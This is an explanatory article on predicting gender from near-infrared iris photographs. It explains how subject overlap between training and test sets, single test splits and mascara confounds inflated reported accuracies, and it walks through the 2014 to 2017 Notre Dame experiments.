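# Mascara as a confound in predicting gender from iris photographs, and how image classifiers are tested for shortcuts

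## How software predicts gender from a photograph of an eye

Gender-from-iris software predicts whether a photographed eye belongs to a man or a woman from the fine texture of the iris, the colored ring around the pupil. Researchers have trained such software since 2007, and some have reported accuracies above 90 percent. In *Gender-From-Iris or Gender-From-Mascara?*, Kuehlkamp, Becker and Bowyer (2017) found that mascara contributed to the accuracy of these classifiers by darkening lashes that the software fails to separate from the iris. Their experiments don't establish how much of the remaining accuracy comes from the iris itself.

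"Gender" here means the male or female label that comes with each photograph in the datasets. Biometrics researchers use "gender" and "sex" interchangeably, as Bobeldyk and Ross (2018) note in *Analyzing Covariate Influence on Gender and Race Prediction from Near-Infrared Ocular Images*.

### From photograph to prediction

Systems that predict gender from the iris use cameras and mostly software from iris recognition, which identifies individual people by the pattern of the iris. The cameras light the eye with near-infrared light, just beyond visible red. In *How Iris Recognition Works*, Daugman (2004) gives the band as 700 to 900 nanometers and explains that this light does not bother the person facing the camera. Near-infrared light also brings out rich detail in dark brown irises, whose texture is hard to see in ordinary light, because longer wavelengths penetrate further into the layers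 of the iris. Bobeldyk and Ross add that near-infrared light does not make the pupil react, so the texture keeps its shape while the camera takes the picture.

Each photograph is a grayscale picture of one eye. The Notre Dame "Gender From Iris" (GFI) dataset holds 3,000 pictures of 1,500 people, each measuring 480 by 640 pixels. Besides the iris, each picture shows the white of the eye, both lids, the lashes and some skin. Researchers call this surrounding area the periocular region.

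The next step, segmentation, finds the iris in the picture. Daugman's program tries circles with different centers and radii, averages the brightness around each one, and picks the circle where that average changes most abruptly as the radius grows. It finds the edge of the pupil and the outer edge of the iris this way, then runs a similar search with arcs to find the eyelids.

Two irises are still hard to compare at this point, since one may be larger in the picture and the other may have a wider pupil. (The pupil's radius can be anything from a tenth to eight tenths of the radius of the iris.) So the software unrolls the ring into a rectangle of fixed size. For each angle θ it takes the point on the pupil's edge, (x_p, y_p), and the point on the outer edge, (x_s, y_s), and reads off the brightness at equal steps along the line between them:

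x(r, θ) = (1 − r) · x_p(θ) + r · x_s(θ)
y(r, θ) = (1 − r) · y_p(θ) + r · y_s(θ)

Here r runs from 0 at the edge of the pupil to 1 at the white of the eye, whatever the size of the pupil. Daugman likens this to stretching a rubber sheet. Tapia, Perez and Bowyer, in *Gender Classification from the Same Iris Code Used for Recognition*, used 20 steps of r and 240 steps of θ to produce a rectangle of 20 by 240 pixels, called the normalized iris. Its first row runs along the pupil and its twentieth along the white.

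Lids and lashes often cover part of the iris, and unrolling carries them into the rectangle. The segmentation software therefore also produces an occlusion mask, a black-and-white map the same size as the rectangle, which marks the spots that appear to be covered by a lid, a lash or a reflection. Later steps ignore those spots. But the mask is only an estimate. *Predicting Gender From Iris Texture May Be Harder Than It Seems* (Kuehlkamp and Bowyer, 2018) shows examples of normalized irises that still contain material from outside the iris after masking. The classifier processes whatever the mask misses as iris texture, which is one way mascara can affect the prediction.

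Many systems then run a texture filter over the rectangle. A Gabor filter is a short ripple of fixed wavelength that responds strongly where light and dark alternate at the same spacing. A local binary pattern records which of each pixel's neighbors are brighter and which are darker, and the program counts how often each arrangement occurs. Tapia and colleagues used a Gabor filter with a wavelength of 18 pixels and reduced its response at each of the 4,800 positions to a single bit. The resulting string is an iris code, which recognition systems also use to identify people, so predicting gender from it requires no new measurement of the eye. In most experiments, they also masked the quarter of the bits most likely to flip between two pictures of the same eye.

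Finally, a classifier turns these numbers into "man" or "woman". A support vector machine draws a boundary between the two classes of training examples, leaving the widest possible gap to the nearest examples on either side. A neural network passes the numbers through layers of weighted sums, and training adjusts the weights until the output agrees with the labels. A neural network can also use raw pixel brightness instead of the texture filter's output, and Kuehlkamp and colleagues tried both. Either way, the classifier receives a list of numbers and a label, without any indication of which numbers came from iris tissue and which from an eyelash.

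To score a classifier, researchers hold back some of the photographs, commonly a fifth, and count how often it classifies those correctly. When the classes are balanced, they compare the result with 50 percent. GFI contains 750 men and 750 women, so a program that guessed at random, or labeled every picture "woman", would be right about half the time. Tapia and colleagues therefore expect a score of about 50 percent from a strip of iris that holds no information about gender. The baseline is higher when the classes are unbalanced. Bobeldyk and Ross describe an early dataset of 100 men and 50 women, on which labeling everyone "man" would be right about two thirds of the time. Scores also vary by chance. On a test set of 300 pictures, random guessing scores between about 44 and 56 percent in 19 runs out of 20.

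### Why anyone wanted gender from the iris

The most practical reason for predicting gender from an iris was to speed up searches. An iris recognition system identifies a person by comparing their iris code with stored ones, and Tapia and colleagues point out that knowing the gender first could halve the average search time.

How much searching a gender prediction saves depends on its accuracy. Suppose the database holds equal numbers of men and women, and the system searches the predicted gender first, then the other if it finds no match. For an enrolled person, the system searches a quarter of the records on average when the prediction is correct and three quarters when it is wrong. Without a prediction, it searches half. At accuracy p, the expected share is p/4 + 3(1 − p)/4, which saves a fraction p − 1/2 of the work of an unordered search. A perfect classifier therefore saves half of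 the work, one that is right 90 percent of the time saves 40 percent, and one that is right 65 percent of the time saves only 15 percent. Kuehlkamp and Bowyer also mention the option of skipping all male records when searching for a woman. That is safe if the gender is known, but with a classifier that is wrong one time in ten, the system would fail to find one enrolled person in ten.

The search may also not have needed shortening. By 2004, Daugman had already reported a million comparisons in 1.7 seconds on an ordinary server. The time saved would matter mainly for very large databases, and Tapia and colleagues mention the growing use of iris recognition in large populations, including in India and the United Arab Emirates.

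The other main use is describing people whom the system does not recognize. Commercial iris systems typically record neither a face nor a fingerprint, so when a stranger tries to get through a secured door, the system has only a picture of the eye. Bobeldyk and Ross suggest that a description such as "middle-aged, male" could help investigators narrow a list of suspects, and that software might still produce one when the picture is too blurred to identify anyone. Tapia and colleagues also had marketing in mind, with shop displays that change according to who is standing in front of them.

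Much of the interest in these uses has moved from the iris to the whole eye region. In *Periocular Soft Biometrics*, Alonso-Fernandez, Hernandez-Diaz and Bigun (2026) survey the prediction of gender, age and ethnicity from this wider area. They say it carries more information about these traits than iris texture alone. They propose using the predictions to filter surveillance footage and to spot synthetic faces whose parts do not match, and they list cosmetics as a confounding factor.

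### The proposed biological basis

Iris texture can reveal gender only if men's and women's irises differ in a way that a camera can capture. Bobeldyk and Ross searched the medical literature for such differences. Their best candidate for texture is a report by Larsson and Pedersen that men have more Fuchs' crypts, which are diamond-shaped pits in the front layer of the iris. They also cite a finding that women with normal sight have wider pupils, but they saw no significant difference in pupil size between the men and women in their own data. Other differences lie outside the iris, in the tear glands and the cornea, and they accept that several of these may not show up in a flat near-infrared picture.

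Some independent evidence links crypts to gender. For *Analysis of iris surface features in populations of diverse ancestry* (2016), Edwards, Cha and colleagues photographed the right eyes of about 1,450 young adults in Toronto and graded the crypts in each on a four-step scale. Men tended to have higher grades than women in all three ancestry groups, with odds of a higher grade 1.54 times as large in the East Asian group, 1.72 times in the European group and 2.07 times in the South Asian group. The other four features they graded, which included pigment spots and the furrows around the rim, were not associated with gender.

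Edwards and colleagues call the association weak, and it would be a poor predictor of gender. An odds ratio of 1.72 could mean, for example, that 57 percent of men and 43 percent of women have crypts above some grade. Guessing "man" for everyone above that grade and "woman" for everyone below it would then be right 57 percent of the time, which is the best any cut-off could do at that odds ratio. For the highest of the three ratios, the maximum is about 59 percent. The accuracy possible from crypt grade alone is therefore far below the accuracies reported for the iris.

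The texture may still differ in ways that no anatomist has graded, but Kuehlkamp and colleagues observe that after a decade of work on classifying irises by gender, no one had described what a male or a female iris texture looks like. Daugman compared the left and right irises of 324 people, which share the same genes, and found that their codes differed as much as the codes of strangers. The fine pattern therefore appears to come from chance events during development, and a gender signal would have to lie in some coarser property, such as the overall number of pits.

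### Confounds, shortcuts and the intended signal

Even when a classifier scores well above 50 percent, the score does not show how it made its predictions. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts the possible decision rules by the data on which they work. Its example is a small neural network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right.

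A classifier could answer "star" whenever the picture contains a white pixel, but every picture does, so this rule fails even on the training data. An overfitted rule gets the training pictures right but fails on new pictures made in the same way. A shortcut, such as a rule based on position, gets both right because the new pictures have the same arrangement, and it fails only when someone moves the stars and moons. The intended rule uses shape and works wherever the objects are. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the objects, their network dropped to random guessing because it had learned position. Nothing in the training pictures indicated that the network should use shape instead.

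The same four kinds of rule are available to a classifier that predicts gender from the eye:

| Kind of rule | Example | Training photographs | New photographs of the same kind | Photographs where makeup and gender come apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | "Woman" if there is a pupil | Chance | Chance | Chance |
| Overfitted | Memorized details of single photographs | Works | Fails | Fails |
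| Shortcut | "Woman" if the lashes look dark and thick | Beats chance | Beats chance | Fails |
| Intended | Iris texture | Works as far as textures differ | Works as far as textures differ | Works as far as textures differ |

A confound is something in the data that correlates with the label but is not what the researchers want the classifier to measure. Mascara is a confound in the Notre Dame photographs because only women wear it. The intended signal is the property the researchers say the classifier uses, in this case the texture of the iris. A shortcut is a decision rule that does well on the usual test data by using a confound, and fails when the confound no longer predicts the label. A classifier trained on data with a confound may not have learned a shortcut, so finding makeup in the photographs does not prove that a particular classifier relies on it.

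Which signal counts as intended depends on what someone wants to claim. Geirhos and colleagues say it is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". A shopkeeper showing different advertisements to men and women might be satisfied with a program that detects mascara, as long as enough of the women who come in wear it. But that program would provide no evidence for the scientific claim that iris texture differs between men and women.

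Geirhos and colleagues list the "Clever Hans effect" among other names for the problem. Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with a hoof before crowds in Germany in the early 1900s. A commission looked for tricks in 1904 and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the horse could see the person asking. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not. He was responding to a slight change in posture that questioners unknowingly made when the taps reached the right number.

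## How overlapping subjects and single test splits inflated the early results

Reported accuracies for predicting gender from the iris rose from about 75 percent in 2007 to about 91 percent in 2014. Part of the rise came from how researchers divided their photographs into training and test sets. If photographs of the same person appear in both sets, a classifier can score well by recognizing that person. If researchers test on only one random split, chance alone can change the score by several percentage points.

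### The reported accuracies

*Learning to predict gender from iris images* (Thomas, Chawla and colleagues, 2007) was the first attempt at the task. It used 57,137 photographs and combined texture measurements with seven geometric ones, such as pupil area. Its classifier, a large set of decision trees, was right about 75 percent of the time, and just over 80 percent when only Caucasian subjects were used.

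Four years later, in *Predicting Ethnicity and Gender from Iris Texture*, Lagree and Bowyer reported much lower accuracy, about 62 percent at best, on 600 photographs of 60 people. They suggested that their much smaller dataset, simpler texture filters and different classifier might explain the gap. In 2012, Bansal, Agarwal and Sharma reported 83 percent on 300 photographs of 100 men and 50 women, against a baseline of 67 percent.

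Tapia, Perez and Bowyer reported the highest early accuracy in 2014, in *Gender Classification from Iris Images using Fusion of Uniform Local Binary Patterns*. They cut the normalized iris into small overlapping windows, counted the local binary patterns in each window, and gave the classifier all the counts. Kuehlkamp and colleagues later listed the result as 96.67 percent, while Tapia and colleagues, in their 2016 paper on iris codes, put it at "just over 91%". Both numbers come from the 2014 paper, in which the classifier was right about 145 of 150 men (96.67 percent) and 129 of 150 women (86 percent), or 91.33 percent overall.

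In 2015, Fairhurst, Erbilek and Costa-Abreu reported up to 90 percent accuracy in *Exploring gender prediction from iris biometrics*. Tapia and colleagues reported 89 percent in 2016 using both eyes.

| Year | Work | People | Photographs | Were people kept apart? | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Thomas and colleagues | About 300 | 57,137 | Accounts differ | 75 to 80 |
| 2011 | Lagree and Bowyer | 60 | 600 | Yes | 48 to 62 |
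| 2012 | Bansal and colleagues | 150 | 300 | Accounts differ | 83 |
| 2014 | Tapia and colleagues | Fewer than 500 | 3,000 | No, because of an error | 91 |
| 2015 | Fairhurst and colleagues | 200 | 1,600 | Yes | 50 to 90 |
| 2016 | Tapia and colleagues | 1,500 | 3,000 | Yes | 75 to 89 |

Later papers disagree about how the 2007 study divided its data. Lagree and Bowyer (2011) say it covered about 300 people and kept all the photographs of each person together, but Kuehlkamp and colleagues (2017) say it did not keep them together. Kevin Bowyer was an author of all three papers. Bobeldyk and Ross found that the 2007 paper does not state whether training and test subjects were separate. The division matters because 57,137 photographs of 300 people would mean about 190 photographs each. If the photographs were divided at random, the classifier would already have seen practically everyone in the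 test data.

### Recognizing the person instead of the gender

Overlap between training and test subjects is especially harmful here because iris texture identifies people very well. Without using any information about gender, a program could give each test photograph the label of the most similar iris in the training data. If the training data contained another photograph of the same eye, the program would nearly always find it and answer correctly. For a person who wasn't in the training data, it would be right about half the time.

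A trained classifier can get a similar result without any explicit search by fitting details peculiar to each person in the training data. This overfitted rule still passes the test when the new photographs show the same people.

A simple model gives a sense of the size of the effect. Suppose the classifier recognizes the person in a share s of the test photographs, and is right about the others with probability a. Then

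score = s + (1 − s) · a

A classifier that could not tell men's irises from women's (a = 0.5) would score 91 percent if it recognized the person in 82 percent of the photographs.

The remedy is a person-disjoint split, in which no person appears in both the training and the test data. Lagree and Bowyer measured the effect of such a split on predicting ethnicity, not gender. They had 1,200 photographs of 120 people, half of them Asian and half Caucasian, with five photographs of each eye. They used ten-fold cross-validation, dividing the data into ten parts and testing on each part in turn after training on the other nine. Their classifier was right 90.58 percent of the time when they kept each person's photographs in one part, and 96.17 percent when they assigned photographs to parts at random. The photographs, features and classifier were the same, so overlap alone cut the measured error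 rate by more than half.

They also kept each person's left and right eyes together. Daugman had found that the iris codes of a person's two eyes differ as much as those of strangers, but Lagree and Bowyer cite other evidence that the two irises are similar in texture. A classifier that represents texture differently from an iris code might therefore recognize a person from the opposite eye.

As a control, Lagree and Bowyer also put 120 people into two arbitrary groups, balanced for gender and ethnicity, and trained three classifiers to predict who was in which group. The groups had no general difference to learn, and the classifiers scored 48.4, 50.3 and 50.5 percent when no person appeared in both the training and test data. Repeating this control with overlapping subjects would measure the leak directly, since the classifiers could beat chance only by recognizing individuals.

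Overlap does not always produce a visible gain. Bobeldyk and Ross describe a neural network by Singh and colleagues that scored 82.53 percent on a dataset of 356 people and 60,259 photographs. The protocol guaranteed only that no photograph appeared in both the training and test sets, so the same person could appear in both. The same kind of network scored 83.17 percent on GFI when no person appeared in both sets. The two datasets differ in other ways, so this comparison is less informative than Lagree and Bowyer's, but it is a reason not to assume that every score from overlapping data is far too high.

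### The error in the 2014 dataset

Because of a mistake in selecting the images, the 2014 paper's dataset contained fewer than 500 people, with about six photographs each. The paper wrongly describes it as one left-eye and one right-eye photograph from each of 750 men and 750 women, and its abstract wrongly calls the test set "subject-disjoint". Bobeldyk and Ross noticed the shortage of people during their own experiments. Tapia and colleagues confirmed the error by email and explained it in their 2016 paper.

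The authors had tried to split the data properly by setting aside 20 percent of the men and 20 percent of the women for testing. But because each person had several entries, the split worked much like a random split of photographs. If each person had three photographs of the left eye, about 96 percent of the left-eye test photographs would have had at least one other photograph of the same eye in the training data.

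For the 2016 paper, Tapia and colleagues assembled the corrected GFI dataset, which does contain 1,500 people. In their comparison, a support vector machine that used the whole iris code had scored 87.33 percent for the left eye and 84.66 percent for the right on the faulty dataset. On the corrected dataset it scored 77.33 and 74.66 percent, ten percentage points lower for each eye.

Their best method lost less accuracy. It used only the bits of the iris code that were most informative about gender and least redundant with one another, and its accuracy fell from 91 to 85.33 percent for the left eye and from 89 to 84.33 percent for the right. The smaller fall does not necessarily mean that this method relied less on recognizing people, because a more accurate method leaves fewer errors for recognition to correct. In the model above, the falls correspond to recognizing about 44 percent of the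 people from the left eye and 39 percent from the right with the whole iris code, and 39 and 30 percent with the selected bits.

These estimates assume that the two datasets are equally difficult apart from the overlap, which may not be true. The corrected dataset contains at least three times as many people, and a classifier trained on more people should be better at learning any real difference between men and women. If so, overlap had added more than the ten-point fall suggests.

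### The 2017 comparison

Kuehlkamp and colleagues tested a neural network on the corrected GFI dataset and on an earlier version that had several photographs per iris. They gave the network the raw brightness of each pixel and averaged its accuracy over ten random splits, each with 80 percent of the data for training and 20 percent for testing. Accuracy was 77 percent, plus or minus 2.6, when subjects overlapped between the training and test sets, and 61 percent, plus or minus 2.9, when they did not.

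Their figure for the overlapping data is close to the 78.52 percent that a support vector machine using raw brightness scored in the 2014 paper. To go from 61 to 77 percent, the network would have to recognize the person in about 41 percent of the test photographs, which is similar to the estimates for the whole iris code. Kuehlkamp and colleagues also concluded that the network had learned features of particular people.

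Overlapping subjects do not explain all the differences in reported accuracy. Tapia and colleagues scored 77 and 75 percent on GFI using binary codes from a Gabor filter. Kuehlkamp and colleagues used Gabor filters on the same dataset, with the same segmentation software, and averaged only 57 percent. Their best texture features reached 66 percent. Neither group had the same person in both the training and test sets. The groups used different classifiers and represented the filter's output differently, and either choice might matter, but the papers do not establish why the results differ so much.

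### How much luck is in one test split

Kuehlkamp and colleagues criticized earlier work for relying on a single random split of the data. They report that accuracies from single splits in their own experiments ranged from 40 to 100 percent. Chance in choosing the test subjects cannot account for a range this wide.

When a classifier has true accuracy p and the test contains n independent people, the standard error of its score is

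√(p(1 − p)/n)

A test set made from a fifth of GFI has 300 people. At 61 percent accuracy, the standard error is 2.8 points, so about 19 tests in 20 should score between 55 and 67 percent. At 77 percent, the standard error is 2.4 points and the range is 72 to 82 percent. These standard errors are close to the spreads of 2.9 and 2.6 points that Kuehlkamp and colleagues measured.

A classifier that is right 77 percent of the time would score 100 percent on 300 independent cases about once in 10³⁴ tests. The overlapping dataset has several photographs of each person, so a test set drawn from it amounts to fewer independent cases. But even with only 100, a perfect score would occur about once in 200 billion tests. A score of 40 percent is nearly as surprising, because it is well below the 50 percent or so expected from guessing on 300 balanced cases.

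The range of scores is inconsistent with the reported standard deviation if both describe the same ten trials. In any set of ten numbers, none can be more than 2.85 standard deviations from the average. With an average of 77 percent and a standard deviation of 2.6 points, every trial would have to score between about 69 and 85 percent, so the extreme scores must come from other runs. Kuehlkamp and colleagues tried several network layouts and image sizes, and some of those networks may have trained badly. Because the researchers do not explain the range, it is poor evidence of how much accuracy depends on the choice of split.

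Their advice to average over many splits is still sound. An uncertainty of five or six points in either direction is enough to reorder many of the published methods. The advice also applies to the results of Tapia and colleagues, who evaluated only once, on 20 percent of the data. Their table gives margins of less than one point for each accuracy, but the sampling error for 300 people at 77 percent is about 2.4 points. Even so, luck probably doesn't explain why accuracy fell by ten points in both eyes after they corrected the dataset.

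Lagree and Bowyer's 62 percent accuracy is uncertain because their study included only 60 people. If a classifier that is wrong about one photograph of a person tends to be wrong about the others, the standard error could be as large as 6.3 points, which would put the result only about two standard errors above chance.

Choosing the best method by its test score also biases the reported accuracy upward. The 2014 paper compares eleven sets of features, with accuracies from about 60 to 91 percent. If eleven equally good methods were each tested on an independent set of photographs, the best score would on average be 1.6 standard errors too high, or nearly four percentage points for methods that are right 80 percent of the time. The bias in the 2014 paper was probably smaller, because its methods were tested on the same photographs and were clearly not equally good.

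Testing on new people is a good check on both problems. Tapia and colleagues did this in 2016 with photographs of 324 people who were not in GFI. Accuracy fell from 85.33 to 76.66 percent for the left eye, from 84.33 to 78.33 percent for the right, and from 89 to 82.33 percent with both eyes. They blamed many of the errors on poor segmentation around the lashes, especially lashes with mascara.

Kuehlkamp and colleagues averaged their results over ten splits of GFI, and Kuehlkamp and Bowyer used thirty person-disjoint splits in their follow-up study. Averaging removes most of the luck in who ends up in the test set, but every split draws on the same people. With the 1,500 people in GFI, an accuracy of 61 percent still has an uncertainty of about 1.3 points, however many times researchers split the data.

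### High scores since 2019

Scores close to 100 percent have continued to appear. In 2019, a convolutional neural network (a network that applies small learned filters across an image) scored 98.88 percent on a dataset of 3,000 iris photographs, half of men and half of women. Its developers used augmentation, which means adding altered copies of photographs, to produce 15,000 images, or five for every original. They used 9,000 for training, 3,000 for testing and 3,000 for validation.

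The meaning of this score depends on whether the developers made the copies before or after dividing the photographs. If they divided the photographs first, all copies of an original would stay on the same side of the split. If they made the copies first and then divided all 15,000 images at random, about 97 percent of the test images would have a version of the same photograph in the training data. The abstract doesn't give the order of the two steps or the number of people, so we can't tell from it whether there was a leak. It credits augmentation with a significant improvement in test accuracy, but that could happen in either order.

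There is similar uncertainty about the 99 percent that Hasan and Mstafa (2025) report in *Exploring the Feasibility of Deep Learning Techniques for Accurate Gender Classification*. The paper appeared online in 2025, but its comparison table dates the model to 2023. The network uses color photographs of the whole eye region, so the result does not measure iris texture. The photographs come from the CVBL dataset, which has three photographs of each eye for 720 university students.

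Hasan and Mstafa used 3,114 images for training, 554 for testing and 554 for validation, but they do not say whether they kept all of a student's photographs in the same set. If they assigned photographs individually at random, about 998 in every 1,000 test photographs would show a student who also appeared in training.

The test set does not look like a simple random draw of photographs. CVBL has 350 men and 370 women, so 554 photographs chosen at random should include about 270 of men, give or take 11. The test set has 327. Choosing whole students at random would produce an imbalance this large about once in thirty tries, while choosing single photographs would almost never produce one. But this is weak evidence that the training and test sets had no students in common. The images might have been in some particular order, and the paper's counts are not entirely reliable. For a second dataset,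 on which the network scored 96 percent, the text gives 1,579 test images, but the table of results adds up to 1,729. That dataset consists of eyes cropped from face photographs on a website, and the paper does not report how many people it includes.

Another paper, *Authentication through gender classification from iris images using support vector machine*, reports 98 percent on CVBL. Two near-perfect scores on the same dataset do not confirm each other if both methods were tested on students who also appeared in their training data, so how each group divided the students matters here too.

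Researchers were still working on the problem in 2025. *Hybrid Deep Learning Approach for Age and Gender Classification from Iris Images* uses the iris, and *Performance evaluation of enhanced deep learning classifiers for person identification* uses the wider eye region. Abu-Naser (2025), in *Classification of Male and Female Eyes Using Deep Learning*, reports 94 percent accuracy on training images and 91 percent on validation images. A gap this small usually suggests that a network has not memorized its training data. It would be much weaker evidence if the same people appeared in both sets, because memorized details would then raise the validation score too.

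Using different people for training and testing would solve only part of the problem with these datasets. If women in both sets wear makeup, a classifier can still use it to predict the gender of someone who isn't in the training data.

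## How mascara enters the iris data, and what the 2017 experiments found

Mascara makes lashes look thicker and darker in near-infrared photographs, and lashes often hang across the iris. Researchers at Notre Dame first studied mascara as a problem for identifying people. They then noticed that it caused errors in predicting gender, and in 2017 they found that it could also raise a gender classifier's accuracy. Kevin Bowyer worked on all three studies.

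### Earlier signs of a problem

In *Effects of mascara on iris recognition* (SPIE, 2013), Doyle, Flynn and Bowyer found that makeup makes two pictures of the same eye match less well. Makeup raised the false non-match rate, which is the share of same-eye comparisons that a recognition system wrongly rejects. A system can lower this rate by accepting looser matches, but it then accepts more strangers, so they held the rate of false matches fixed. Random interference with the picture could also raise the false non-match rate, but mascara can help a classifier predict gender only if it changes the picture in a similar way from one woman to the next.

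In 2016, Tapia and colleagues found that the iris-code bits their method selected as most useful for predicting gender lay all over the iris, but more densely in an area that "may correspond" to the part that lids and lashes can cover. If these bits reflected only iris texture, there would be no obvious reason for them to be concentrated in the part of the iris that is least reliably visible.

The second observation comes from their test on 324 new people. They tagged each photograph with its main visible problem, such as straight lashes hanging over the iris. Their classifier misclassified 67 of the 117 left-eye photographs tagged for straight lashes (57 percent) and 78 of the 117 right-eye ones (67 percent). It misclassified only 22 of the 282 well-segmented left-eye photographs (8 percent). Photographs tagged for straight lashes made up 12 percent of the left-eye set but a third of its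 errors.

Error rates above 50 percent are worse than guessing. The left-eye error rate could easily be due to chance, because the dataset has three photographs of each eye and the 117 photographs may show as few as 39 people. The right-eye error rate would still be about two standard errors above 50 percent with only 39 people, so the lashes may have pushed the classifier toward the wrong answer.

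Tapia and colleagues concluded that mascara makes women's irises harder to classify, because it increases the otherwise relatively small effect of an unmasked lash on the picture. They do not report how many of the 117 photographs showed women or how many showed mascara.

They also segmented the new photographs by hand, and accuracy rose by 8 percentage points for the left eye, to 84.66 percent, and by 7 points for the right, to 85.33 percent. This gain doesn't show that the classifier was using iris texture. Hand segmentation may have helped by excluding lashes that interfered with the texture, but it probably also marked the lashes more completely, and the outline of the covered area can itself be a clue to gender.

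### Two routes from an eyelash to a prediction

In a paper presented at the 2017 Winter Conference on Applications of Computer Vision, Kuehlkamp and colleagues describe two ways that mascara can make women's irises easier to identify as female.

Lashes that hang in front of the iris appear as streaks in the normalized rectangle, which is made by unrolling the ring-shaped iris. The unrolling always starts at the same angle, so the upper lid lands in roughly the same columns of every rectangle as long as the person's head is upright. A classifier can learn to give those columns extra weight.

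If the segmentation software misses a lash, the lash stays in the rectangle as a streak and is treated as iris texture. Mascara makes the streak wider and darker, which lowers the average brightness of the supposed iris and strengthens the edges that texture filters respond to. Eyeliner can have a similar effect, although it goes on the lid rather than the lashes.

If the software does detect the lash, it adds that spot to the occlusion mask, and the brightness of the lash no longer counts. But thick, dark lashes may be easier to detect, so mascara can still make the masked area larger. The masked spots also need some value when a neural network processes the picture. Kuehlkamp and colleagues colored them black for one of their networks, so that network still received the outline of the lashes the software had removed.

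Better segmentation software alone would therefore not remove the confound, because each additional lash it detects would change the mask instead of contaminating the texture.

### How mascara can cause both errors and correct answers

The 2016 paper treats mascara as a source of errors, while the 2017 paper treats it as a source of correct answers. Mascara can have both effects on the same classifier.

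In the GFI dataset, just over 60 percent of the photographs of women show eye makeup, and none of the photographs of men do. A photograph without visible makeup therefore shows a man about 71 percent of the time. Imagine a classifier that ignores the iris and answers "woman" when it detects makeup and "man" when it doesn't. Suppose it judges correctly whether makeup is present in a share q of the photographs, both with and without makeup. It will then be right about a share q of the men, a share q of the women with makeup, and only 1 − q of the women without. With equal numbers of men and women,

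accuracy = ½ · q + ½ · [0.6 · q + 0.4 · (1 − q)] = 0.2 + 0.6 · q

A perfect makeup detector would predict gender with 80 percent accuracy. A detector that identified makeup correctly 77 percent of the time would reach 66 percent, the best accuracy that Kuehlkamp and colleagues obtained from the normalized iris. It would misclassify 77 percent of the women without makeup, along with any men whose natural lashes were dark enough to pass for mascara. The calculation shows how much makeup could contribute to accuracy in a dataset like GFI, but not how much any actual classifier relied on it.

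It also doesn't fully explain the errors in the 2016 paper. Tapia and colleagues blamed mascara when their classifier mistook women who wore it for men, but a makeup detector would usually classify those women correctly. The iris code may account for the difference. Its bits discard most of the information about how dark a streak is, and a bit can flip if the lash lies slightly to one side. Mascara could therefore be mostly interference for a classifier that uses these bits, though it is a fairly steady cue for a network that uses brightness.

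Alternatively, many of the misclassified photographs may have shown men with long, straight lashes, whom the classifier took for women. The 2016 paper doesn't break down its results for straight-lash photographs by gender or makeup, so those results can't distinguish between these explanations.

### The makeup labels

To test whether makeup mattered, Kuehlkamp and colleagues marked every photograph in GFI that showed mascara or eyeliner. This gave them three groups: men, women with visible makeup and women without. Of the 1,500 photographs of women, about 900 show makeup and about 600 don't.

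Annotators judging makeup by eye could have missed a light coat of mascara, so some women in the "no makeup" group may have worn it. A classifier could then score above chance on that group by detecting the mascara. Annotators who knew or could guess which subjects were women may also have mistaken naturally dark lashes for mascara in women but not in men. Kuehlkamp and colleagues do not report how often the annotators agreed, which would have given some idea of how many labels were doubtful.

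### Predicting gender from brightness alone

Photographs of women with makeup were darker on average than photographs of the other two groups, both across the whole picture and within the segmented iris. Kuehlkamp and colleagues used this difference to build a very simple classifier, which labels a picture "woman" if its average brightness falls below a threshold.

Raising the threshold correctly identifies more women but also mislabels more men. At one threshold, the same percentage of women and men are mislabeled, and that percentage is called the equal error rate. Guessing gives an equal error rate of 50 percent. For men against women with makeup, it was about 37 percent, so that threshold was right about 63 percent of the time. If brightness follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, the average for women with makeup is about two thirds of a standard deviation below the average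 for men.

The brightness distributions for men and for women without visible makeup were almost identical, and a similar threshold classified gender correctly only about 50 percent of the time. If women's irises were darker than men's for anatomical reasons, the irises of women without makeup should have been darker too.

The result also loosely limits how much heavy makeup the annotators could have missed. If one in five photographs in the "no makeup" group had actually shown makeup, with the same effect on brightness as in the other group, the threshold would have been right 52.6 percent of the time, which is hard to distinguish from "about 50 percent". Light makeup would presumably darken the picture less, so the annotators could have missed even more of it.

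The comparison is between different women, so it doesn't prove that makeup caused the darkening. Women who wear mascara may differ from other women in age, ancestry or something else that affects the photograph. Kuehlkamp and colleagues show two pictures of the same eye, one with mascara and one without, which illustrate the effect but don't measure its size. Makeup is still the most likely explanation, because mascara darkens lashes and the software leaves some lashes in the iris region.

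Kuehlkamp and colleagues then compared the threshold with a neural network that used the raw brightness of every pixel in the normalized iris. The network was right about 60 percent of the time, and they suggest that it may have learned nothing more powerful than average brightness. But the threshold's score of 63 percent leaves out women without makeup, while the network's score includes them. If the threshold worked no better than chance on those women, it would be right about 58 percent of the time on the full dataset, which is close enough to the network's score to make the suggestion plausible. Showing whether the network used brightness would require comparing its answers with the threshold's on individual photographs.

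### Predicting gender from the mask alone

To test the mask route, Kuehlkamp and colleagues gave a neural network only the occlusion mask, a rectangle of black and white pixels showing which parts of the iris the software marked as covered. The mask contains no iris texture. The network was a multilayer perceptron, a simple type in which every unit in one layer is connected to every unit in the next. It predicted gender correctly about 60 percent of the time, roughly as often as the networks that received the iris.

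This shows that the mask contains information about gender, so a classifier that receives a masked iris can score above chance without using any texture. That information could come from mascara, or from differences between men and women in how far they open their eyes, the shape of their lids or the natural length of their lashes. Kuehlkamp and colleagues do not report how the mask-only network performed on women with and without makeup. If it did much better on women with makeup, that would support mascara as the explanation.

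The result also bears on the network that used raw brightness. Its input was the masked iris, so it could use both the shape of the mask and the pixels that remained visible. If each source alone allowed 60 percent accuracy and the two were independent, a classifier that combined them well would be right about 64 percent of the time. The network scored about 60 percent, so the visible pixels may have added little information beyond the mask's shape, or the network may have combined the two poorly.

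*Impact of Occlusion Masks on Gender Classification from Iris Texture* (2024) tried to measure how much the mask contributes to accuracy. It paired a man's iris with a woman's iris that had a similar mask, then hid every spot that was covered in either picture. Each combined mask appeared once with a man and once with a woman, so its shape no longer predicted gender. The study found that masks can account for 6.92 percent of the accuracy on average. A classifier that scores 66 percent would lose about 7 percentage points if that figure is in points, or 4.6 if it is a share of the score.

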